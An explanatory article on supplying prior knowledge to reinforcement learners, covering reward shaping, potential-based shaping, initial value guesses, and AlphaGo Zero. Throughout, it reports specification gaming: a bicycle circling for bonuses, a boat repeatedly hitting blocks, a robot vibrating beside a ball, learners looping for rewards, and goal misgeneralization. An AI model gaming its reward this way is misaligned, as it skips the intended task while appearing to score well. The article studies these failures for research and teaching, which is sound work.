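# Supplying prior knowledge to reinforcement learners without altering the reward

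## How a learner is rewarded, and how extra rewards go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the program, usually called the agent or the learner, receives after each action, and it defines the task. Designers often have some idea of how to do the task, such as which objects matter or what has to happen first. An obvious way to supply this prior knowledge is to add small rewards for signs of progress. But the learner then pursues these extra rewards, and it may be able to collect them without doing the task. Several other methods supply the same knowledge in different ways. Whether they avoid this problem or only move it elsewhere depends on the method.

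### A small task

In a simple example, a learner moves up, down, left or right on a grid of squares that contains a key, a locked door and a goal square behind the door. The learner picks up the key by walking onto it, and the door opens only if the learner has the key. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, while every other move gives 0.

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. Here that means the learner's square and whether the learner has the key, because a learner in front of the door can go through and soon reach the goal only if it has the key. An action is one of the four moves.

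The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma between 0 and 1:

return = R₁ + gamma × R₂ + gamma² × R₃ + …

With gamma at 0.9 and a reward of 1 for entering the goal, a learner that enters on its tenth move earns a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. One that enters on its twentieth move earns about 0.14, so the shorter route is better.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function is the learner's estimate of the return it can expect from a state, or from an action in a state. Under the best policy, the state one move from the goal has a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on back through the door to the key and the start. Once these values are right, the learner can act well just by stepping to the neighbouring state with the highest value. Many algorithms spend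 most of their effort estimating these values by working backwards from rewards the learner has already received.

### Why a sparse reward is slow

A reward like this one, which is zero except on rare events such as finishing the task, is called sparse. Until the learner reaches the goal by chance, it has no success to work backwards from, and every policy looks equally worthless.

A learner that moves at random can take a long time to find a reward. Suppose only one sequence of ten moves leads from the start to the goal, and the learner picks each move at random from four. The chance of producing that sequence in one attempt is 1 in 4¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. On average, the learner needs about a million attempts, or ten million moves, to receive its first reward. Even after 1,048,576 attempts, there is a 37 per cent chance that it has received none. If the route is twenty moves long, the average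 rises to about a trillion attempts.

A real grid is usually easier than this, because several routes may be equally short and a learner that is allowed to wander can reach the goal by a detour. Traps that end the attempt make it harder. But unless something guides the search, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the route. Even a little guidance can greatly reduce that number. Suppose the learner is told when its first five moves are right. It now has to find two sequences of five moves, each with a chance of 1 in 1,024, which takes about two thousand attempts instead of a million.

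### What people bring to such a task

People don't search like this, and one experiment measured how much their prior knowledge helps them. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a browser game very similar to the grid above. They modelled it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game notorious among researchers for its sparse reward. The player takes a key and then reaches a door, getting past ladders, spikes and an enemy, and the only reward is 1 at the end. The researchers told players nothing about the goal. They then redrew the game in several versions, each of which hid some kind of visual knowledge but kept the same underlying structure and shortest solution, and gave each version to 120 new players.

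| What the version hid or changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 | 6 |
| What objects mean (plain coloured blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces can bear or lift the player | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| What objects mean (reversed, so that spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Surfaces, and that things which look alike behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
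| Object meanings, and which blocks are objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of this visual knowledge about objects | 20 | 40 |

The order is a little surprising, because knowing that a distinct-looking thing is worth approaching helps even more than knowing that keys open doors. Nearly all players went to the key before the door when everything was visible, but only 42 of the 120 did when plain blocks replaced the objects. The last row probably understates the difficulty, since many players gave up on that version and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing.

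The learning algorithms of the time needed far more practice than people did. On a smaller and simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or about 6,500 once new textures had removed the visual cues. A learner built to seek surprising situations needed about 4 million on either version. A3C, then a standard algorithm, did not come close to solving the small game in 10 million steps. Hiding the meaning of objects made no significant difference to the surprise-seeking learner, as expected, since it had no such knowledge to lose. But it was nearly twice as slow when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attributed this to its convolutional network, which treats similar patches of an image in similar ways. Its designers had therefore supplied some prior knowledge through the architecture, perhaps without thinking of it as such.

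### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reward shaping is the direct way to give a learner more rewards. The designer adds extra rewards along the way, intended to guide the learner towards the task's own reward. If R is the task's reward and F is the extra reward, the learner trains on R + F. In the grid, F might be a small bonus for every move that brings the learner closer to the goal.

The standard example of an extra reward going wrong is in Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their learner had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. This is hard to learn by trial and error. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, mentions a reinforcement learning approach that still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides. To help their learner, Randløv and Alstrøm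 gave it a bonus for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away. So the bicycle went round in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, about its starting point.

The bicycle can collect more reward by riding in circles than by riding to the target. Suppose the bonus is one point for each metre gained on a target 1,000 metres away. A circle of radius 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it 60 metres back on the other half, without a penalty. Riding straight to the target earns 1,000 points once, while seventeen laps earn 1,020, and the bicycle can keep circling for more. It also helped that circles of a certain radius are a very stable way to ride.

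Later accounts tend to change where the bicycle circled. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, have it circling the goal, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) likewise describes a reward for moving near the goal without reaching it. The original version is, if anything, worse, because the bicycle could keep collecting its bonus without getting anywhere near the goal. Most retellings also leave out the eventual success. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), Randløv and Alstrøm got a bicycle to a target 1,000 metres away, using one neural network to balance and another to steer.

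Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the failure with a short corridor. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so one step forward and one back give a net reward of 1. Without discounting, a learner that repeats this forever collects more reward than any learner that reaches the goal.

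Discounting reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the key-and-door grid, with a bonus for each move towards the goal, a learner one move from finishing can enter the goal and collect 1 plus the bonus, or step back and forth forever and collect the bonus on every second move. The more weight the learner gives to future rewards, the smaller the bonus needed to make stepping back and forth worth more. The bonus must exceed about 0.27 when gamma is 0.9, but only about 0.02, a fiftieth of the goal's reward, when gamma is 0.99.

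The bicycle is one of many such cases. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also describes a soccer robot that earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing game in which a bonus for hitting green blocks along the course changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Bonuses learned from data can go wrong too. Marklund and colleagues discuss a learner in *Montezuma's Revenge* whose reward function, learned from data, gave credit for being close to success. The learner climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there.

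Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues attribute it to the specification, not the learning algorithm, and add that a weaker algorithm might never find the loophole. If so, a bonus that has been harmless so far may cause problems when a better learner trains on it.

Some bonuses avoid this flaw. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that bonuses of one form leave the best policies unchanged. In effect, the learner loses on every retreat the bonus it gained for the advance.

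### Five other routes

A designer who would rather not add progress bonuses has other ways to help.

Demonstrations are recorded examples of the task being done, which the learner can copy or learn from. *Learning From Demonstration* (Schaal, 1997) took the idea from people, who rarely try to learn anything from scratch. A curriculum is a planned sequence of tasks, settings or starting points, usually from easy to hard. The learner in the grid might begin right beside the goal and start further back as it improves. Hindsight relabelling stores a failed attempt as a successful attempt at the outcome it did reach, so a walk that ended in the wrong corner becomes an example of how to get to that corner. An action prior favours some actions before the learner has seen any reward, for instance by making it unlikely to walk into walls. With intrinsic motivation, the learner generates its own reward,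 which might be larger for squares it has seldom visited.

### Four questions to ask of each

The easiest of the four questions to settle by proof is whether a change to training leaves the set of best policies the same. A change that does has a property called policy invariance, which the bicycle's bonus lacked. However, a proof of policy invariance gives little information about what a learner does when training stops before it reaches a best policy.

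If help adds to the learner's score, the learner can collect it instead of doing the task, as happened with the bicycle and the boat. Help that adds nothing to the score can't fail in quite this way, so it matters where each method puts the designer's knowledge.

Designers are sometimes wrong about how to do a task, and a learner may not recover from a mistaken hint. People's own prior knowledge can mislead them too. In another game, Dubey and colleagues put a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space around them. The 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' assumption kept them away from the places where they would have found out it was wrong, and a learner with a strong enough hint could get stuck in the same way.

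Even when the reward is correct, a learner may pursue the wrong goal in new situations, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. If the key is always in the top left corner during training, a learner that heads for the key and a learner that heads for the corner earn the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish between them. When the key is moved, the second learner still goes to the corner, which is now empty.

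## The case for keeping prior knowledge out of the reward

In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) argue that designers should use the reward only to tell the learner what to achieve, and put any advice on how to achieve it somewhere else.

Their example is a program that learns chess. The natural rewards are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else, with nothing extra for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If captures earned a reward too, the program might find a way to take its opponent's pieces even if it lost the game as a result. With a reward of 0.2 per capture and no discounting, a program that takes twelve pieces and loses would score 1.4, while one that takes a single piece and wins would score 1.2.

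Unlike the bicycle, this program can't collect its bonus forever, because its opponent has only fifteen pieces it can take. Making the bonus small reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At 0.05 per capture, even fifteen captures can't make a loss worth more than a win, but a chess player mostly chooses between better and worse chances of winning, and the bonus still distorts that choice. Three extra captures per game add 0.15 to the reward, while turning five wins in every hundred into losses lowers the average by only 0.10, so the program would accept the extra losses to get the captures.

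It isn't always obvious whether a reward specifies what the agent should achieve or how to achieve it. In Sutton and Barto's examples of sensible rewards, a walking robot earns reward for moving forward, and a robot that collects empty cans might lose reward for bumping into things. Although both resemble progress bonuses, moving forward is the walking robot's whole task, and people presumably want a robot not to bump into things whether or not this helps it find cans. The bicycle's task was to reach a destination, so riding in the right direction was only a means. A rough test is whether the designer would still want the behaviour if it did nothing for the rest of the task.

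### A guess that learning can correct

When the reward is sparse, Sutton and Barto recommend giving the learner a better starting policy or a better initial value function. For the second of these, they offer a formula, here written out in full:

estimated value of s = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … + v₀(s)

Here s is a state and v₀(s) is the designer's guess at the return the learner could get from s under the best policy. The x's are features, numbers that describe the state, such as 1 if the learner has the key and 0 if it doesn't. The w's are weights, which the learner adjusts with experience. They all start at 0, so the first estimate is the guess. The guess never changes, and learning adds a correction to it.

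In the key-and-door grid, a designer might guess each state's value from its distance to the goal and forget about the lock. The square in front of the door is two moves from the goal, so with gamma at 0.9 the guess there is 0.9. If the learner has no key and fetching it takes six moves each way, it can enter the goal on its fourteenth move at the earliest, and the true value is 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. The correction to the guess has to reach about −0.65.

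The learner finds this out by bumping into the door. It receives no reward and stays in the same state, which it values at 0.9. Discounting that value by 0.9 for the move gives 0.81, which is below its estimate of 0.9, so it lowers the estimate a little. Further bumps lower it again, until going somewhere else looks better.

A wrong reward gets no such correction. If the designer pays a bonus for standing at the door, the learner really does receive it, and more practice only makes its estimate of the bonus more accurate. A guess about value is a prediction of future rewards, so the rewards that arrive can prove it wrong. Nothing the learner receives can prove the reward itself wrong. (Bonuses of the form that Ng, Harada and Russell studied are a special case, because they can have the same effect as a starting guess.)

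### When a wrong guess doesn't wear off

In the simplest case, the learner estimates the value of a single action and moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward. If that fraction is a tenth, the starting guess still makes up 35 per cent of the estimate after ten tries, but only 0.5 per cent after fifty. The starting guess's share depends on how many times that particular action has been tried, so in a large task a learner may finish training with its guesses about rarely visited states almost intact.

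It may also stop visiting them because of the guess. Sutton and Barto ran 2,000 random problems in which a learner chose 1,000 times among ten actions with noisy rewards. A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate found the best one in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action were disappointing and it never tried that action again. A learner that chose at random a tenth of the time usually found the best action. A guess that is too low can also make a learner abandon the best action, just as disappointing first samples did here.

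A guess that is too high is safer, because the learner tries the action, gets less reward than estimated and switches to another. In the same problems, setting every initial estimate far too high made even the learner that never chose at random try all the actions several times. So a designer who isn't sure of a guess should probably err on the high side.

The features must also be able to express the correction. If no feature records whether the learner has the key, the learner must apply the same correction at the door with and without it. That correction will be wrong in at least one case, so part of the designer's mistake will be permanent. Sutton and Barto write that the features determine the quality of the final solution as usual, and they warn that a guess may not speed up learning. The guess stops affecting the final solution entirely only if the features could have expressed the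 guess too.

A bad starting policy can be harder to correct than a bad guess about values. Many algorithms improve a policy by making well-rewarded actions more likely, but they can do this only for actions the learner takes. Suppose the key is five moves to the left and the starting policy moves left 1 per cent of the time. The learner's chance of walking straight to the key is one in ten billion, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a learner that moves at random. Even with good exploration, these algorithms are usually guaranteed only to reach a policy that no small change improves. There may be several such policies, and the starting policy can determine which one the learner reaches.

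### Experts and pigeons

Sutton and Barto also suggest learning from an expert when the designer can't write down a good reward. The learner can copy the expert's actions, or infer a reward that would explain them and then train on that. The second method, inverse reinforcement learning, puts the expert's knowledge into the reward. It also can't recover the expert's reward exactly, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A constant reward, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes every policy equally good. So the learner may well be rewarded for things the expert did only as a means to an end.

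They also recommend a technique that the psychologist B. F. Skinner called shaping. Skinner and his colleagues tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by rewarding it for swiping a wooden ball with its beak, but after a long wait it still hadn't swiped. They began to reward anything that slightly resembled a swipe, at first perhaps just looking at the ball, and then only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was sending the ball off the walls of its box. For an artificial learner, the designer starts with a reward the learner can already earn and changes it in stages into the intended one. The designer may also make the task itself easier at first.

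This seems to be an exception to their own rule, at least for a time. A pigeon fed for looking at a ball is being rewarded for a means to an end. But unlike the bicycle's bonus, the trainer later withdraws this reward, so looking at the ball then earns nothing. The early stages in effect give the last stage a starting policy and starting values. A bad habit from those stages should therefore wear off under the same conditions as a bad guess, and persist if the learner explores too little or stops training too soon.

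### Leaving human knowledge out altogether

Sutton has also argued for a stricter view, that designers should supply as little of their own knowledge as possible in any part of the system. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds the same pattern across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build in what they know about a problem, which helps for a while, but progress stalls and a more general method using far more computation eventually overtakes theirs. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been working on programs that used human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

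Sutton attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. The cost hardly changes during one research project, so adding knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, the growth in computation matters much more. He accepts that a program could in principle benefit from both, but working on one takes time from the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that stop it from making good use of more computation. He wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

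This complaint differs from the one about chess captures. A starting guess that wears off does the learner no lasting harm, but on this view the work of creating it may still have been wasted.

Silver and Sutton (2025) add in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human knowledge can limit what a learner achieves. If a person scores each action by how good it looks, the learner can't discover a strategy that the person doesn't appreciate. They imagine that an agent trained to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. To get beyond the thought it was trained on, an agent would have to test its beliefs against the world.

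However, one of their main examples started from human work. AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, first learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice about good starting points better than it fits the strict view.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known evidence for the strict view comes from Go, a two-player board game played with stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning. In October 2017, the company announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and saw no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned.

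The program used a neural network that assigned a probability to each move in a position and estimated who would win. Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to decide which moves to examine. This search usually found stronger moves than the network alone would have chosen. The program then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the actual winner, and used the improved network to guide later searches. The only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

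The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. Sutton and Barto give the rating for the three-day run, and Silver and colleagues give the others.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in 2016 |
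| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | No | 4,308 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, after 40 days | No | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

A DeepMind blog post quoted in Scientific American credits the gain to a program "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result to suggest that reinforcement learning can do much better than reliance on human expertise.

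The 100–0 match is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two programs differed in more than their use of human games. When Silver and colleagues tested the network designs separately, they found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and that merging two networks into one added around another 600. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and handcrafted features. After three days, AlphaGo Zero was well below Master's rating. It overtook Master in a second run with a network twice as deep, so some of the final margin may come from the extra size and training. The results do show that human games were unnecessary for reaching the top level in Go, and that they gave Master no lasting advantage.

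Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict experts' moves. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting their moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. By then AlphaGo Zero was probably playing differently from people. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences and later favored previously unknown variations. It was also slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

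Even AlphaGo Zero used some human knowledge. Its designers gave it the exact rules, including how to score a finished game, and matched its network to the grid of the board. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a Go position. Sutton thinks designers should leave symmetries, among other things, for the learner to find.

### Tasks that aren't board games

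The obvious objection is that most hard tasks are not like Go. A Go program can simulate any move perfectly with very little computation, and the rules determine the winner. In self-play, it always has an opponent of about its own strength. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. A robot that needed one minute per attempt would take more than nine years to make that many, not counting repairs. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods have kept winning but asks how wide a range of problems suits search and learning.

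Silver and Sutton admit that the game-playing agents did not move from simulators to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards. They reply that agents can now act in the real world through computers, where many measurable results could serve as rewards. A health assistant might train on a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor on exam results. A neural network could select and combine these signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback could correct poor choices. An agent could also learn a model of the world and plan with it instead of a perfect simulator.

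Silver and Sutton give a reasonable account of where rewards might come from, but it's less reassuring about whether those rewards would be the right ones. An exam result is a sign that someone has learned Spanish, but a tutor could raise it by drilling past papers. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and adjust the reward, as people do when they set goals for each other, but they don't promise perfect alignment. They also warn that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

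The reply does little to address how slow and expensive real attempts can be. Silver and Sutton themselves point out that trials of a new drug can't be completed overnight, and they see a possible safety benefit in such delays because they may slow AI self-improvement. But a designer who can make only a few hundred attempts has good reason to supply any available prior knowledge. Today's language models start with a great deal of it because they learn from human text before any reinforcement learning.

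## The case for guiding through the reward

There are two good reasons not to ban hints from the reward, although Sutton and Barto advise designers to keep them out. Some extra rewards provably can't change which policies are best. And a learner with little memory or foresight may come closer to the designer's goal when it is rewarded for something other than that goal.

### Bonuses that the learner pays back

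Potential-based shaping starts from a potential, a number Φ(s) that the designer assigns to each state, usually higher for more promising states. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner receives a bonus equal to the potential of the state it enters, slightly discounted, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus of this form doesn't change which policies are best, whatever the task's reward.

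To see why, add up the extra rewards for three moves, from s₀ to s₃, with the same discounting as in the return:

[gamma × Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + gamma × [gamma × Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + gamma² × [gamma × Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = gamma³ × Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, however many moves there are. If s₃ ends the attempt and the designer gives every final state a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In an attempt that never ends, discounting shrinks the other term towards 0, as long as the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and, as Klassen points out, nearly best policies stay nearly best.

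In an example with three squares in a row, A, B and the goal, gamma is 0.9 and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The designer sets the squares' potentials to 0.9, 1 and 0, respectively.

| Move | Task reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| B to the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

Going from A to B and back loses 0.171, because the 0.19 penalty comes on the second move and is discounted by a tenth. A learner that repeats this loop forever gets a return of −0.9, while one that walks to the goal gets 0. Without the extra rewards, the returns would be 0 and 0.9, so the gap is 0.9 either way.

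These potentials equal the true values of the states under the best policy, so every correct move gives a reward of 0, every wrong move gives less, and the learner needs to look only one move ahead. But the guarantee also holds for bad potentials. Suppose the designer gets the order backwards, giving A a potential of 5 and B a potential of 0. Moving from A to B now gives a reward of −5, and stepping back gives 4.5. A learner that starts at A and walks to the goal gets −5 + 0.9 × 1 = −4.1, while one that goes back and forth forever gets −5. The goal is still better by 0.9, though this would be hard to detect early in learning.

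### What the theorem rules out

The theorem also has a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only safe kind, but only if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards.

Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular task. On the three squares, a bonus of 0.1 for each move towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away, does not change the best policy, because it is well below the 0.27 at which stepping back and forth becomes worthwhile. If the reward for reaching the goal were 0.3 instead of 1, the same bonus would be too large. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. But checking a bonus this way requires knowledge of the task that the designer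 may be relying on the learner to acquire.

### The same updates as a starting guess

Some learners keep their value function as a table with one number, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, a learner that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′ computes

error = r + gamma × (highest Q-value in s′) − Q(s, a)

and then changes Q(s, a) by a fixed fraction of the error.

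Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives the extra reward F. The other receives only the task's reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Suppose that after some number of moves, each entry in the second table is still exactly Φ(s) above the matching entry in the first, as it was at the start. Both learners now experience the same move. Writing Q for the first learner's table, the second learner's error is

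r + gamma × (highest Q-value in s′ + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

= r + [gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + gamma × (highest Q-value in s′) − Q(s, a)

The part in square brackets is F, so this is also the first learner's error. Both tables therefore change by the same amount and still differ by Φ(s), and the same reasoning applies to the next move.

Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect the differences between the actions' Q-values. Most learners choose actions by these differences, including those that always take the action with the highest Q-value and those that sometimes pick at random. These learners behave identically whether Φ is used to shape the reward or to raise the starting Q-values.

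For such learners, adding a potential-based bonus to the reward has the same effect as putting prior knowledge in the initial value function, as Sutton and Barto recommend. This weakens the objection that experience can correct a wrong guess about value but never a wrong reward. The bonus's effect wears off just as an initial guess's does, because the learner later loses the bonus it gained. The objection still applies to the bicycle's bonus, which the learner kept.

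The equivalence also removes much of the reason for shaping. Wiewiora concludes that when the states fit in a table, the designer should set the initial Q-values and leave the reward unchanged. Shaping has the same weaknesses as setting initial Q-values. If the values are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

The proof covers Q-learning with a table and extends to closely related algorithms, but it assumes that both learners have the same experiences and choose actions based on differences in value. A neural network has no table in which to write starting values. Adding a potential is easier, because the designer only has to compute it for the states the learner visits. The potential can also use information that the learner never receives.

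### Learning with a correct guarantee and a bad hint

Two potentials with the same guarantee can affect training very differently. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured this in 160 training runs, with their main comparisons registered in advance. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

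The learner starts in one corner of a nine-by-nine grid, with the goal in the opposite corner. A wall or a line of lava, with a single gap, separates the two corners. The layout changes with every attempt. Stepping into lava ends the attempt with no reward. The learner has no memory and sees only a patch of seven by seven or five by five squares.

One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and another on the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. A further group of learners received a bonus for getting closer in a straight line and no penalty for moving away, much as in the bicycle example. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, where 1 would mean success from the start. Each figure is the mean of ten runs.

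| Obstacle and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Bonus with no charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

The shortest-path potential helped where the learner had trouble finding the gap. With the task reward alone, most failed attempts on the lava grid ran out of time on the near side. The shortest path leads through the gap, while the straight line often leads into the lava. The straight-line potential gave no clear gain anywhere, and it made learning significantly slower on the wall grid with the small view. The advantage of the shortest-path potential over the task reward alone was barely statistically significant with the large view, but clearer with the small one.

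This test is also rather favorable to shaping, because computing the shortest path takes a complete map, which the learner never saw. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test how much of the gain came from this information and how much from supplying it through the reward.

None of the 20 runs learned the task when the learner got a bonus for moving closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away. A learner could collect a discounted total of about 2 in bonuses by stepping back and forth between two squares, whereas reaching the goal gave at most 1 in task reward. The straight-line potential used the same distances but included the penalty, and most of its runs learned the task. The penalty therefore made a large practical difference, even when the hint itself was of little use.

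Shaping also led to more deaths early in training. In the first 500,000 of 3 million steps, the share of attempts that ended in lava was:

| View | Task reward only | Shortest-path potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 22.5% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
| 5 × 5 | 18.7% | 43.0% | 58.2% |

This can happen because final states must have a potential of 0. The potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava also has a potential of 0 because it ends the attempt. With the straight-line potential, stepping into lava halfway along gives an immediate extra reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, the discounted extra rewards add up to 1 whether it ends in lava or at the goal, so only the goal's own reward makes reaching it better. A learner that has never reached the goal doesn't know about that reward yet, so policy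 invariance is a poor safety guarantee for a robot that can break during training.

One failure remains unexplained. On the wall grid with the small view, all ten runs without shaping learned, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never did. A negative potential gives the learner a small bonus for standing still, about 0.01 per step at the starting square when gamma is 0.99. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this bonus was the cause, so they added 1 to the potential of every non-final state. This turned the bonus into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed.

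### Good hints and bad starting values

Adding a constant can help with a different problem. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true value of every state. The learner quickly found a good route when all its Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on one after 100,000 steps.

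For example, with gamma at 0.9, a state ten moves from the goal has a true value of about 0.387, so a correct move earns a total reward of 0 and a step back earns about −0.074. If the Q-values start at 1, the learner's new estimate for the correct move is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This is below 1, so the learner lowers that move's Q-value and tries another move. If the Q-values start at −1, the new estimate for the step back is −0.074 − 0.9 = −0.974. This is above −1, so the learner raises the wrong move's Q-value and tends to repeat it. Enough experience corrects both mistakes, but by then the learner may have lost the time the hints could have saved.

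The remedy is to shift all the potentials except those of final states. When the Q-values start at 1, subtracting 1 from the potentials adds 0.1 to the reward for each ordinary move. The correct move then has a value of exactly 1, and wrong moves have lower values. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the shift cancels the effect of the poor initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko tried three starting values on a grid that rewarded only the goal, and for each, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

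The shift can reward the learner for ending an attempt without reaching the goal. In a version of the grid where each step gave a reward of −1, with gamma at 0.95 and Q-values starting at 0, the matching shift was −20. Because final states keep a potential of 0, ending an attempt anywhere added about 20 to the reward, even if the learner had only run out of time. In some runs the learner found the goal very quickly, while in others it kept returning to the place where time had once run out.

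Small steps toward the goal can also be penalized. At a potential of 0.5 with gamma at 0.99, a move that raises the potential by less than about 0.005 earns a negative extra reward, because the discount subtracts more than the move adds. A designer therefore has to match the potential to the learner's starting values, the size of its steps and how attempts end. Policy invariance doesn't require this matching, but it can determine whether the shaping helps.

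### Hints from data and from language models

Designers who can't write a good potential may try to estimate one from records of earlier attempts. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, show how this can fail when whoever produced the records could see something the records omit. In their example, a robot walks down a hallway, and being stable is worth 5.5 while being unstable is worth 5.0. Records from a skilled demonstrator, who always knew the right step size, make both states appear to be worth 10. Records from a bad demonstrator give −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so a potential based on them penalizes the robot for regaining its balance.

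Li and colleagues suggest shaping the reward with an upper limit on each state's value, calculated to allow for whatever the records omit. They prove that this shaping improves the bound on the reward lost during learning for one type of learner that favours actions it is still uncertain about. This result goes further than policy invariance because it concerns how fast the learner improves.

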